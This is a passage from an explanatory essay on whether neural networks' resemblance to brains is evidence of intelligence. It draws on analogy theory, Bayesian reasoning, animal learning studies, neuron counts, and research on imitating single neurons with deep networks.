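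In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions under which a resemblance can count as evidence. First, the known case must have a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, such as a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it. For example, among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess the guess, a mathematician checks which steps of the proof about squares have a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than counting the ways boxes resemble rectangles, which would not help.

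The resemblance meets Bartha's first condition only if the features that networks share with brains have something to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that they don't, but Rumelhart had already given a reason to think they do. He called it misleading to argue, as people often do, that hardware doesn't matter because the same program runs equally well on vacuum tubes and transistors. The argument holds for ordinary computers because they all have the same general design, but a really different design makes different procedures easy to carry out. He thought that much of perception and memory consists of finding the best fit to many constraints at once. This is very hard to do one step at a time but easy for many simple parts working together.

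If Rumelhart was right, the arrangement of neurons contributes something that their material does not. For tasks such as recognising a face, that satisfies Bartha's first condition. It is much weaker support for a claim about intelligence in general, because an earthworm's neurons also work in parallel. The connection Rumelhart described explains why brains are good at a certain kind of problem, but not why some brains can handle so many more problems than others.

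The second condition is harder to satisfy. Nobody has an account of the brain comparable to the proof about squares, so nobody can check that each step of it works for units. The best anyone can do is look at the known differences and ask whether any is likely to matter. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Sutskever doubted that spikes did, because people who built networks with spiking units had found that they had to make these networks imitate ordinary ones to get them to work. That is some evidence that spikes don't matter, but it could equally mean that researchers had not yet discovered how to train spiking networks properly.

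The ten-layer argument does better on both conditions than a general appeal to likeness. It specifies the connection, that recognition can take only as many steps as the neurons have time for. It also identifies the difference that would break the connection, a neuron that does far more in one step than a unit can. But meeting Bartha's conditions may not make a conclusion probable. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes analogies that make a hypothesis more probable from those that only make it worth investigating. Sutskever needed only the weaker kind to assume the likeness and carry on, since he intended to run the experiment.

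### Putting numbers on a resemblance

A person who does want a probability can use Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a belief. It is simplest when stated in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a design will become intelligent, and the evidence is that the design resembles the brain in a particular way. So the ratio is the share of successful designs that have the resemblance, divided by the share of failed designs that have it.

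Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of designs succeed, and that the resemblance is present in 60 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures. The odds of success start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, which is 3, so for a design with the resemblance the odds rise to 3 to 49 and the probability of success to 3/52, or about 5.8 per cent.

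Counting designs gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 designs, 20 succeed and 980 fail. The resemblance is present in 12 of the successes and 196 of the failures, so 12 of the 208 designs that have it, or 5.8 per cent, succeed. That is nearly three times the 2 per cent success rate for all designs, but about 94 per cent of designs with the resemblance still fail. People might overrate the resemblance if they looked only at the 12 successes, or dismiss it if they looked only at the 196 failures.

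Now suppose that 55 per cent of the failures have the resemblance instead of 20 per cent, while the share among successful designs stays the same. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.09, and the resemblance raises the probability of success only from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. The resemblance is now nearly useless as evidence because it is almost as common among designs that fail as among those that succeed.

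Calling a resemblance "no evidence" means claiming that its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Yudkowsky's list of failures cannot establish that, because it includes neither of the two rates needed to calculate the ratio.

If resembling the brain counts in favour of a design, lacking the resemblance must count against it. In the first example, 8 of the 20 successes lack it, and so do 784 of the 980 failures. A design without it therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of success, half the chance it had before we knew the resemblance was missing. Anyone who counted the perceptron's likeness to the brain in its favour should therefore have thought a little less of the transformer when it arrived, since it owed much less to biology.

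Several resemblances can be stronger evidence than one, but only if each adds new information. Two independent resemblances, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which raises a 2 per cent chance to about 16 per cent. But if everyone who copies the brain's layers also copies its adjustable connections, someone who already knows about the layers learns nothing more from the connections. This is another reason not to judge an analogy by the number of rows in Hesse's columns.

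The arithmetic is easy, but the rates are hard to find. In 2010 no machine had broad intelligence, so nobody could look up what share of successful designs resembled the brain. The only successes were animals, which evolution had produced. The share of failed designs that resembled the brain depends on which designs one counts. If brain-like designs are fashionable, many people will build them, and many of the failures will be brain-like for that reason alone.

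The rates also depend on how one describes the resemblance. In *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of the field, Geoffrey Hinton gave as one reason for studying networks that they resemble the brain much more closely than conventional computers do. This is true, and it may be a reason to prefer networks to other programs. But it is just as true of the many networks that never did anything useful, so it doesn't help predict which networks will succeed. A more exact resemblance, which fewer failures share, might help, but fewer past designs would have it, so the rates would be harder to estimate. People who put a number on the likeness between networks and brains are therefore mostly reporting their own judgement about what matters in a brain. To use Bayes' rule, they have to state that judgement and apply it consistently, but they can't get it from the rule itself.

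### Resemblances that nobody designed

How a resemblance came about affects its likelihood ratio. A designer can arrange units in layers, as the visual cortex does, before anyone knows whether the network will work. If the layers make no difference to performance, they will be equally common in successes and failures, and the ratio will be 1. A resemblance that the designer chose is therefore evidence only to the extent that the copied feature helps the network succeed, and whether it helps is usually what is in dispute.

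A resemblance that nobody chose can also suggest a further resemblance to test. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from medicine. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

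Schaumann could learn something from the curled tails because they suggested that meperidine was acting on the body in the same way as morphine. A curled tail does not relieve pain, and nobody had designed the drug to produce one. The sign was also rare, and he would have learned very little from it if many useless compounds had curled the tails of mice.

A learned resemblance between a network and a brain can work like the curled tail. If training leads a network to the same internal patterns that neuroscientists find in animals, the two may have arrived at the same solution to a problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a match appears in 30 per cent of the networks that succeed and 3 per cent of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so finding a match raises a 2 per cent chance of success to about 17 per cent.

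Not every unplanned match is strong evidence. Photographs are full of edges, so a network trained on them may learn to detect edges, as the brain does, even if it never learns to do much more. The match would then be common among failed networks too. Researchers who compare a network with the brain in hundreds of ways will also find some matches by chance. So when a network learns a feature that the brain also has, researchers still need to check whether failed networks learned it too. Ideally, they should also say which match they expect before they look for it.

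### When better evidence replaces the resemblance

The tails of the mice had been evidence that meperidine would relieve people's pain, but once the tests had shown this more directly, the tails gave doctors no further reason to believe it.

The same can happen with networks. Suppose that 100 designs pass a demanding test and 60 of them resemble the brain. If 54 of those 60 go on to succeed, as do 36 of the other 40, both groups have a success rate of 90 per cent. Once we know that a design has passed, knowing whether it resembles the brain doesn't help us predict whether it will succeed. Statisticians say that the test result *screens off* the resemblance. The resemblance may still have been useful evidence before the test, if designs that have it pass more often.

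Knowledge of the mechanism can have the same effect. An engineer who can calculate a wing's lift doesn't need to ask how closely the wing resembles a bird's. Yudkowsky's test is reasonable as a demand for this better kind of evidence. It misleads only if someone infers from it that weaker evidence is worthless even when nobody has the better kind. A doctor who has no results from human trials, for example, may reasonably consider results from mice.

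Sutskever was in roughly that position in 2010. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that people in machine learning had argued endlessly about the right methods because they had no really hard benchmarks to settle the matter. He also thought it had been rational to doubt neural networks then, because they were the best method for almost nothing. The timing of neurons was one of the few pieces of evidence about what a bigger network might do. After AlexNet, people could judge whether networks could recognise objects from their error rates, so the brain's ten steps added little.

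Better evidence replaces the resemblance only for the question it answers. A high score in object recognition does not show whether a network can plan, and researchers only partly understand the inner workings of large networks. Two networks with the same scores might differ in a feature that supports planning in the brain, which would be a reason to expect better planning from the network that has it. But the argument would have to meet Bartha's conditions, so researchers would need to know what the feature does in the brain and have reason to think it does the same in the network. The argument would also lose most of its value once someone tested both networks on planning.

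## What animals with and without neurons show

Yudkowsky's earthworm example in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* counts against neural networks only if it supports the claim that neurons have little to do with intelligence, rather than just the weaker claim that neurons are not enough. Biologists have evidence about the stronger claim from studying what animals can do with very few neurons and what other organisms can do with none.

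### What earthworms can learn

In 1912 the psychologist Robert Yerkes reported that an earthworm had learned to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze. That arm led to a dark, moist tube, and the other led to sandpaper and either salt water or an electric shock. Psychologists ran similar experiments for decades. But in the 1970s Rosenkoetter and Boice gave their worms a new maze for every trial, and the worms did little better than chance. Earthworms leave mucus behind them, so Yerkes's worm had probably been following a trail.

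*Escape and avoidance learning in the earthworm Eisenia hortensis* (Wilson, Ferrara and colleagues, 2014) recounts this history and then describes a test in which following a trail would not help. The researchers put each worm on a Lego Duplo base plate, whose pegs touched its body as soil would, and watched it under dim red light, which earthworms cannot sense. They measured movement by counting how often the worm's head crossed an imaginary line between neighbouring pegs. In a preliminary test on eight worms, bright white light made them move more, but vibration from a small motor had no effect, so the light could serve as the unpleasant event and the vibration as a warning.

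The main experiment used 18 pairs of worms. One worm in each pair, the "master", had 12 trials, each beginning with 30 seconds of vibration. If it crossed three lines in that time, the light stayed off. Otherwise the light came on for up to 30 seconds, and the worm could end it early by crossing three lines. The other worm received the same number of vibrations and lights, in an unrelated order. Each of its lights lasted as long as the master's had, and its own movements had no effect on them.

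The masters were more likely than their partners to make the required movement, both during the light (p = 0.046) and during the vibration (p = 0.054). If control over the light made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large about 5 per cent of the time. In 13 of the 18 pairs, the master made a larger share of its responses to the light in the second half of the session than its partner did, as expected if it was learning. Wilson and colleagues called the differences small. They also acknowledged that the masters might have moved during the vibration because it had come to signal light, without learning that movement kept the light off.

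This is modest evidence that earthworms learn from the consequences of what they do. A study of leeches, which are related to earthworms, makes it more believable. *Injury alters sensory, motor, and integrative elements underlying operant conditioning* reports that eight leeches got faster at escaping a lit chamber over five trials, even though the researchers used a new chamber each time to rule out scent trails.

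Earthworms may look cleverer at tasks they perform naturally. Darwin found, according to Natural History magazine, that they had drawn about 80 per cent of withered leaves into their burrows by the tip, the easiest way to get a wide leaf into a narrow tunnel. But an instinct could produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from watching the worms how much they understand.

### Smaller nervous systems

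The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses. It crawls backwards when someone taps the side of its dish, but does so less often after repeated taps, a change called habituation. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* (Bozorgmehr, Ardiel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the circuit responsible consists mainly of five sensory neurons and four pairs of neurons that connect them to the rest of the nervous system. The worm also learns associations. *Microfluidic Approaches for Manipulating, Imaging, and Screening C. elegans* describes how it learns to recognise harmful bacteria by their smell and avoid them within a few hours of exposure.

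The worm can even find food in a T-maze. *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?* (Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero, 2022) discusses an experiment in which worms found food in one arm and then went into a maze with no food or scent. More than 70 per cent chose the arm on the same side as before, whereas worms that had found no food the first time split evenly between the two arms. The memory lasted less than five minutes.

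The worms had a slight, constant tendency to turn towards the correct side, which brought them to the wall of the first corridor and then round the corner. So although the result sounds like spatial memory, they did not recognise the junction and pick an arm. A model based on the worm's wiring reproduced the result by strengthening a single connection. The model is incomplete, however, because it produces a turn towards the worm's belly or back. The worm crawls on its side, so one that rolled over between trials should go the wrong way. About half of them did roll over, and they still tended to reach the correct side. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* favours a richer explanation, that the worm holds a plan of action in working memory. Under either explanation, we can tell little about how general an ability is from a description such as "solves a maze".

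Box jellyfish have more neurons than the roundworm but no brain. Each has four small structures called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that the Caribbean box jellyfish learns associations. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* had concluded in 2021 that jellyfish and their relatives do not.

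These jellyfish live among mangrove roots and judge a root's distance by how dark it looks against the water. Bielecki's team put 12 of them in a round tank with pale grey and white stripes, which look like distant roots. According to Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn*, their collisions with the wall fell from 1.8 to 0.78 a minute in about seven minutes, and their average distance from it grew from 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres. Scientific American's *These Adorable Jellyfish Show Learning Doesn’t Even Require a Brain* reports that jellyfish in a plain grey tank kept hitting the wall. Those in a tank with black and white stripes never hit it, so they had no collisions to learn from.

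The researchers also cut rhopalia off and showed them pale bars on a screen, giving them a weak electric pulse in place of each collision. The rhopalia did not respond to the bars at first, but after training they sent the signals that normally make a jellyfish swim away. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs told Science News that he wanted to see more animals tested, because the study had tested few and their performance varied. Catharine Rankin, who studies learning in *C. elegans*, told Scientific American that she wanted to know whether the jellyfish stop avoiding the stripes once they no longer bump into anything.

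Insects can do much more. A honeybee has about a million neurons, according to Giacaglia's *Biological Inspirations for Deep Learning*. In experiments that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, bees learned to choose whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. They then applied the same rule to patterns, and bees that had learned it with smells applied it to colours. This comes closer to intelligence in the sense of competence that extends to new tasks, because knowledge of particular colours doesn't help a bee choose between patterns. But the new task had the same form as the old one.

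### Learning without neurons

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that spreads over surfaces as a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a maze and put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends until a single tube connected the two points by the shortest route. Fluid streams back and forth through the tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid thicken while the others shrink, so the shortest route remains without any part of the cell comparing routes.

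The slime mould also habituates. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine, which repels them, to reach food. Over five days the slime moulds gradually stopped hesitating to cross. They still avoided caffeine, and those that had become used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so they were not merely tired or less sensitive to everything. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, August 2026) presents a model of this kind of behaviour.

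Whether this is learning depends on the definition. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning as any change in a system's internal state, caused by a stimulus, that leads it to respond more appropriately to the same stimulus later. This definition is broad enough that bacteria can learn too, and without the word "appropriately" it would also include a shoe that softens with wear. Still, quinine-specific habituation meets an ordinary standard for simple learning, so an organism can store the effects of experience and use them without neurons.

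Solving the maze is weaker evidence of intelligence than it sounds. Researchers have also used slime moulds to design efficient railway networks and find short routes between many points, but these problems are closely related to the maze, and the researchers chose them partly because they suit the way the cell grows. None of these tasks required the slime mould to apply what it had learned in one task to a different one, as Giurfa's bees did. *Emergence of behaviour in a self-organized living matter network* notes that some organisms without neurons switch between about as many kinds of behaviour as organisms with them, but a wide range of behaviour doesn't imply an ability to transfer learning between tasks.

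Even if neurons aren't necessary for learning, they may make a large difference to what an organism can learn and how fast. The jellyfish changed course after three to five collisions, whereas the slime moulds took days to get used to quinine. These are different kinds of learning, so the comparison is rough. But a neuron can carry a signal quickly to a particular distant cell, which is useful to an animal that has to see a root and steer away from it.

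### Counting neurons

Animals with more neurons can learn more across the range from the roundworm to the honeybee to the human, but this pattern does not hold among large mammals.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion (earlier estimate 12.8 billion) |
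| Long-finned pilot whale | No figure | 37.2 billion, or about 3 billion |

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the cells in one adult male elephant's brain (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). It had three times as many neurons as a human brain, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps control movement, among other functions. The cortex, which handles much of perception, memory and planning in mammals, weighed twice as much as a human cortex but had only a third as many neurons.

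Nobody knows exactly what an elephant does with the 250 billion neurons in its cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that they process sensations from the trunk or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* reports that the cerebellum is relatively about 15 per cent larger in African elephants than in Asian ones. This may reflect how they use their trunks, since African elephants pinch objects between two "fingers" at the tip, whereas Asian elephants have one and tend to wrap the trunk round things. If the trunk is the explanation, most of an elephant's neurons serve one demanding task and add little to its competence at others. A total neuron count predicts intelligence poorly because it gives every neuron the same weight.

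Humans rank above elephants if we count only cortical neurons. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best predictor of ability, and elephants have three times as many of those as humans do. The cortex-only measure fits the elephant partly because they chose it after seeing the elephant's neuron counts. It needs support from other species, and whales could provide an independent test.

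Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that ten pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That was almost twice the human figure obtained by the same method, so they concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why people are cleverer than whales. They counted about 200 neurons per whale under a microscope, in small samples of tissue, and multiplied up to the whole neocortex, so each neuron counted represented nearly 190 million others.

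Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, argue that such estimates are far too high because the samples were too small. They ground up half of a minke whale's brain, suspended the cell nuclei evenly in liquid, and stained the ones from neurons. They then counted the nuclei in a few drops to calculate the total for each piece of tissue. They estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate for the same species. They expect the pilot whale to have about 3 billion, based on similar counts in related land mammals such as pigs and giraffes.

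The two figures for the pilot whale differ twelvefold. Mortensen and colleagues put their sampling error at about 8 per cent, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, and at least one of the methods or assumptions must be badly wrong. The lower figure fits the pattern in other mammals, but it is a prediction by a group that includes the main advocate of cortical counts, and the group's new count covers one whale of a different species. Until somebody applies both methods to the same pilot whale brain, the pilot whale is poor evidence for either side.

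Even an exact count of neurons would not capture their size or how they connect. Neurons in the elephant's cortex are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those in other mammals, counting their branches, and may connect differently. Ability is also difficult to compare between species. Giacaglia reproduces a graph in which ability rises with the number of neurons in the cortex or its counterpart in birds, but the graph measures ability by performance on one simple task.

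### Birds and octopuses

Birds have no layered cortex like ours. Their counterpart, the pallium, has most of its neurons in clusters and packs them very tightly. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, the minke whale's two-kilogram cortex has about as many neurons as the pallium of a macaw, whose whole brain weighs about 20 grams. Crows shape twigs into hooks to pull out prey, and magpies that have hidden food while others watched will move it once they are alone.

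Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. In 2025 *Science* published several studies of how their brains came to differ. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced how neurons form in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits that process sensations are similar in adult birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Zaremba and colleagues compared the genes active in individual cells and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, while many of the excitatory types have diverged.

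Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Our last common ancestor with them was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms, and a central brain that surrounds its gullet. Octopuses can still find their way through mazes and open jars to reach food.

Birds and octopuses are good evidence that flexible problem-solving does not require the layout of a mammal's brain, so the lack of a hippocampus or a six-layered cortex does not by itself rule out intelligence in an artificial network. But because birds, octopuses and mammals all inherited neurons from much simpler ancestors, they provide several separate tests of how neurons can be arranged, and no test of whether another material would work as well.

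### Two probabilities

Every highly intelligent animal has neurons, but most animals with neurons, such as earthworms, are not highly intelligent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 kinds of organism have neurons, and that only two of the 1,000 are highly intelligent, both with neurons. The probability that a highly intelligent kind has neurons is then 100 per cent, but the probability that a kind with neurons is highly intelligent is only 1 per cent. A designer who argues that brains are intelligent and made of neurons, so a thing made of neurons should be intelligent, has mistaken the first probability for the second.

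Neurons are still informative in the example, since 1 per cent of the kinds that have them are intelligent, five times the rate of 0.2 per cent among all organisms. But how informative they are depends on the comparison. They help to distinguish a crow from a mushroom but hardly help to distinguish it from a worm, which also has neurons. If 205 of the 1,000 kinds are animals, and all but five of these have neurons, then learning that an animal has neurons raises the probability that it is intelligent only from 0.98 per cent to 1 per cent.

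A defender of networks can also cite the earthworm, because worms and people use broadly similar cells. According to *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans*, the roundworm's neurons signal with the main chemicals that mammals' neurons use. One of these is dopamine, which plays a part in learning in both. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes mutant roundworms with too little dopamine, which are slower to lose interest in a smell that comes without food. Extra dopamine reduces the problem. If the cells are much the same, the gap between worms and people must come mostly from how many there are, how they connect and what they learn. An engineer can change all three in a network without making its units more lifelike.

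Giacaglia takes this as a reason to build bigger networks. He reasons that animals with more neurons are more capable, so networks with more units should be too, and that networks with as many units as a human brain has neurons might do everything people can. Yudkowsky also called the designer's network "sub-earthworm", and one could reply that the designer should build a larger one.

The animal evidence only partly supports this argument. Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, so having more neurons is not enough if most of the extra ones do one job. Similarly, a huge network trained on a single narrow task might become very good at that task and nothing else. Giacaglia says that networks also need the right data and software, but this makes his prediction much less definite, since the animal evidence does not show which data and software are right.

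The reply also weakens the argument from the likeness between units and neurons. If worms' neurons are about as good as ours, having good neurons does little to explain human intelligence, and a network gains little from units that resemble them. Neurons could still be necessary for intelligence even though they aren't sufficient. The comparison can't test this, because all the animals in it have real neurons, and none has something simpler in their place. Organisms without neurons don't provide a good test either, because a slime mould differs from a bee in almost every other way as well.

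The traits that do vary between animals tend to vary together. An animal with more neurons usually also has a differently organised brain, a different body and more time to learn, and close relatives share many of these traits because they inherited them. Biologists can correct for some of this with statistics, but they cannot triple the number of neurons in a macaw while keeping everything else the same. Engineers can do this with the units in a network, but the results may not hold for neurons.

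## How close artificial units and wiring are to real ones

Computer simulations can give some idea of how much would be lost if something simpler replaced a neuron, which comparisons between animals cannot show. Neuroscientists have used simulations to measure part of the difference that Yudkowsky illustrated with a ball bearing and a foot.

An artificial unit adds up its inputs wherever they come from. Neuroscientists long described real neurons in the same way, as "point neurons" with no internal structure. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020), Christof Koch and others began to undermine this description in the 1980s. They showed that voltage signals fade as they travel along a dendrite towards the cell body, so separate dendrites could process information independently. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found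 in 2003 that imitating a pyramidal neuron (a common type of cell in the cortex) took a network of at least two layers. The first layer represented the dendrites and the second the cell body.

### Imitating one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) took on the harder task of building a network to reproduce a neuron's output spike by spike, to the millisecond. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so they used an existing simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the cell into small compartments and solves thousands of equations to find the voltage in each. Every compartment in the dendrites has a dozen kinds of ion channel. The researchers sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded when the simulated cell fired. They then trained a network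 by backpropagation to predict the cell's output from the same input spikes.

They first tried the method on a much simpler model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Given the last 80 milliseconds of input, a network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) reproduced the neuron's spikes almost perfectly, so one such unit is a good substitute for this kind of model neuron.

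The pyramidal neuron was much harder to model, and networks in which every unit receives signals from the whole previous layer did not fit it well. The team succeeded with a convolutional network that reused the same weights at successive moments, as an image network reuses them across an image. It had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 in total. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

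The score Beniaguev and colleagues used is equivalent to the probability that their network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a randomly chosen millisecond without. The network scored 99.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The percentage of correct predictions would have been a poor measure, because a neuron that fires ten times a second is silent in 99 per cent of milliseconds, and a network that always predicted silence would therefore be right 99 per cent of the time.

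They then removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the simulated cell, and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units fitted it just as well. An NMDA receptor lets current in only if a signal arrives when the membrane around it is already excited, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours are active. A weighted sum cannot express this. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the order and timing of the inputs matter. Most of the extra layers were needed to imitate this mechanism. But the cell without it still required more than the one hidden unit that was enough for an integrate-and-fire neuron, so other mechanisms also contribute to the cell's complexity.

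### What the number of layers measures

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that imitating one neuron takes about 1,000 artificial units. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the brain research centre where the team worked, gives a figure of 600 to 900. These figures measure how many units are needed to imitate a neuron, which can be far more than are needed to do the neuron's useful work, so they don't show that a neuron does as much useful work as a thousand units. Similarly, a network that predicted a falling leaf's position at every millisecond would have to be large, because the leaf tumbles in response to tiny movements of the air, even though the leaf does no useful computation.

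The size of the program needed to imitate a neuron also depends on the program's design. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained a different kind of program on the same simulated cell. Theirs stores values that fade at different rates, as charge and chemicals do in a real neuron, so it doesn't have to work out the cell's state afresh from past inputs every millisecond. The earlier network had about 10 million adjustable numbers. The new program matched its spike predictions with about 53,000, and a version that first added up neighbouring synapses into branches did so with about 8,000, less than a thousandth as many as the earlier network.

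Beniaguev and colleagues had allowed for this by calling the size of their network an upper bound, because a much smaller one might exist that they hadn't found in training. The smaller imitation doesn't mean the neuron is simple, however. Spieler and colleagues still needed between 10 and 20 stored values for accurate predictions, and the fit became much worse when they simplified how the program combined its inputs.

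The precision that Beniaguev and colleagues demanded is another reason for caution. Earlier studies had imitated only a neuron's average firing rate. If the cells that receive a neuron's signals respond mainly to that rate, much of the detail in the larger network makes no difference to the brain. ELSC acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which of these capabilities the brain uses.

Another reason not to treat a neuron as equal to a thousand trained units is that they differ in how they learn. Beniaguev and colleagues think experience could change only the weights in the first layer of the imitating network, which correspond to synapses, because the later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. An ordinary network of the same size can adjust all its weights, so it could learn many things that the neuron could not.

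Segev and London have since defended a stronger interpretation with Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025). They suggest that, under certain assumptions, the depth of the imitating network can indicate the neuron's computing power. They cite a comparison in which networks imitated a rat neuron better than a human one at every depth tested. The difference is probably real, since human neurons have larger dendritic trees and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. But to show that the extra complexity makes human neurons more capable, someone would have to find a task for which the brain uses it.

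The figures could also be too low. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the study only compared one model with another, and a real neuron may do things the simulation leaves out.

### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a more definite example of something a neuron can do and a standard unit cannot. The operation is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and that it switches on when its sum is above zero. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy all four rows of this table:

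| First input | Second input | Exclusive-or | Condition on the unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b is zero or less |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b is above zero |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b is above zero |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b is zero or less |

No choice of weights can do this. Adding the two middle conditions shows that w₁ + w₂ + 2b is above zero. Since b is not positive, subtracting b cannot make the total smaller, so w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, but the last row requires that it not be. According to *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 demonstration that perceptrons could not solve problems of this kind nearly halted research on networks for almost two decades.

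Gidon et al. studied neurons from human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They recorded a previously unknown kind of spike in the dendrites, carried by calcium. Unlike ordinary spikes, these varied in size. They were largest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold, and shrank as it grew stronger. One input can therefore trigger a large spike, while two at once overshoot the threshold and produce a weak one. Shapira and colleagues explain that Gidon et al. demonstrated exclusive-or, a response to either input alone but not to both together, in a detailed simulation of such a cell that they used to work out what the recorded spikes could do.

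Nobody yet knows whether people's brains use this ability. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, said in an article from ECN Berlin that the team lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. He added that almost nothing was known about them in other species, so the discovery only weakly supports the idea that these dendrites explain human intelligence.

An engineer can make up the difference with three simple units. One outputs the sum of the two inputs, and another outputs that sum minus 1, or zero if the result is negative. The third subtracts twice the second output from the first, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows. A single unit could also do it if its fixed function rose and then fell, as the dendrite's response does. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* generalises from cases like this and argues that engineers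 can replace a complicated neuron with several simple units. It applies the same reasoning to timing, since a pattern of spikes and silences over ten moments can become a pattern across ten units at one moment. On this view, using units that poorly resemble neurons makes a network larger but does not limit what it can compute, though training would still have to find the right weights.

### Fifty to eighty layers instead of ten

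If each round of firing takes five to eight layers of units instead of one, the ten rounds in Sutskever's argument take 50 to 80 layers. This rough estimate combines the two sets of figures, and neither Sutskever nor Beniaguev and colleagues calculated it. Timothy Lillicrap, then at the AI company DeepMind, made a similar calculation in reverse, suggesting to Quanta Magazine that an image-recognition network with 50 layers might be equivalent to about ten real neurons.

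The same form of argument still works, since engineers built networks with dozens and then hundreds of layers in the 2010s. But these numbers would have made the argument much weaker in 2010. Martens's ten-layer network gave little reason to expect that training would work with eighty layers. The network would also have needed hundreds of units for each neuron, which would have added to Sutskever's doubts about computing power.

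In practice, AlexNet needed only eight layers to recognise objects. Later networks with 50 or more layers did better, but building them did not require reproducing the timing of real spikes. So whatever NMDA receptors contribute to vision in animals, a network can become good at sorting photographs without closely imitating them.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A brain's abilities may depend less on its individual neurons than on how they connect. Biologists can study this with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. John White and colleagues published one for the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after tracing its neurons through thousands of electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody has built a simulation from the map alone that faithfully reproduces a real worm's behavior.

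One reason is that the map shows which neurons touch but not how strongly each affects the next. The unit in the first worked example gave 0.3 with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. With weights of −0.8 and 0.6, the same inputs give a sum of −0.7, so the unit outputs zero. A diagram of its two connections would look the same in both cases. Researchers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size under a microscope, but errors in thousands of estimates can add up.

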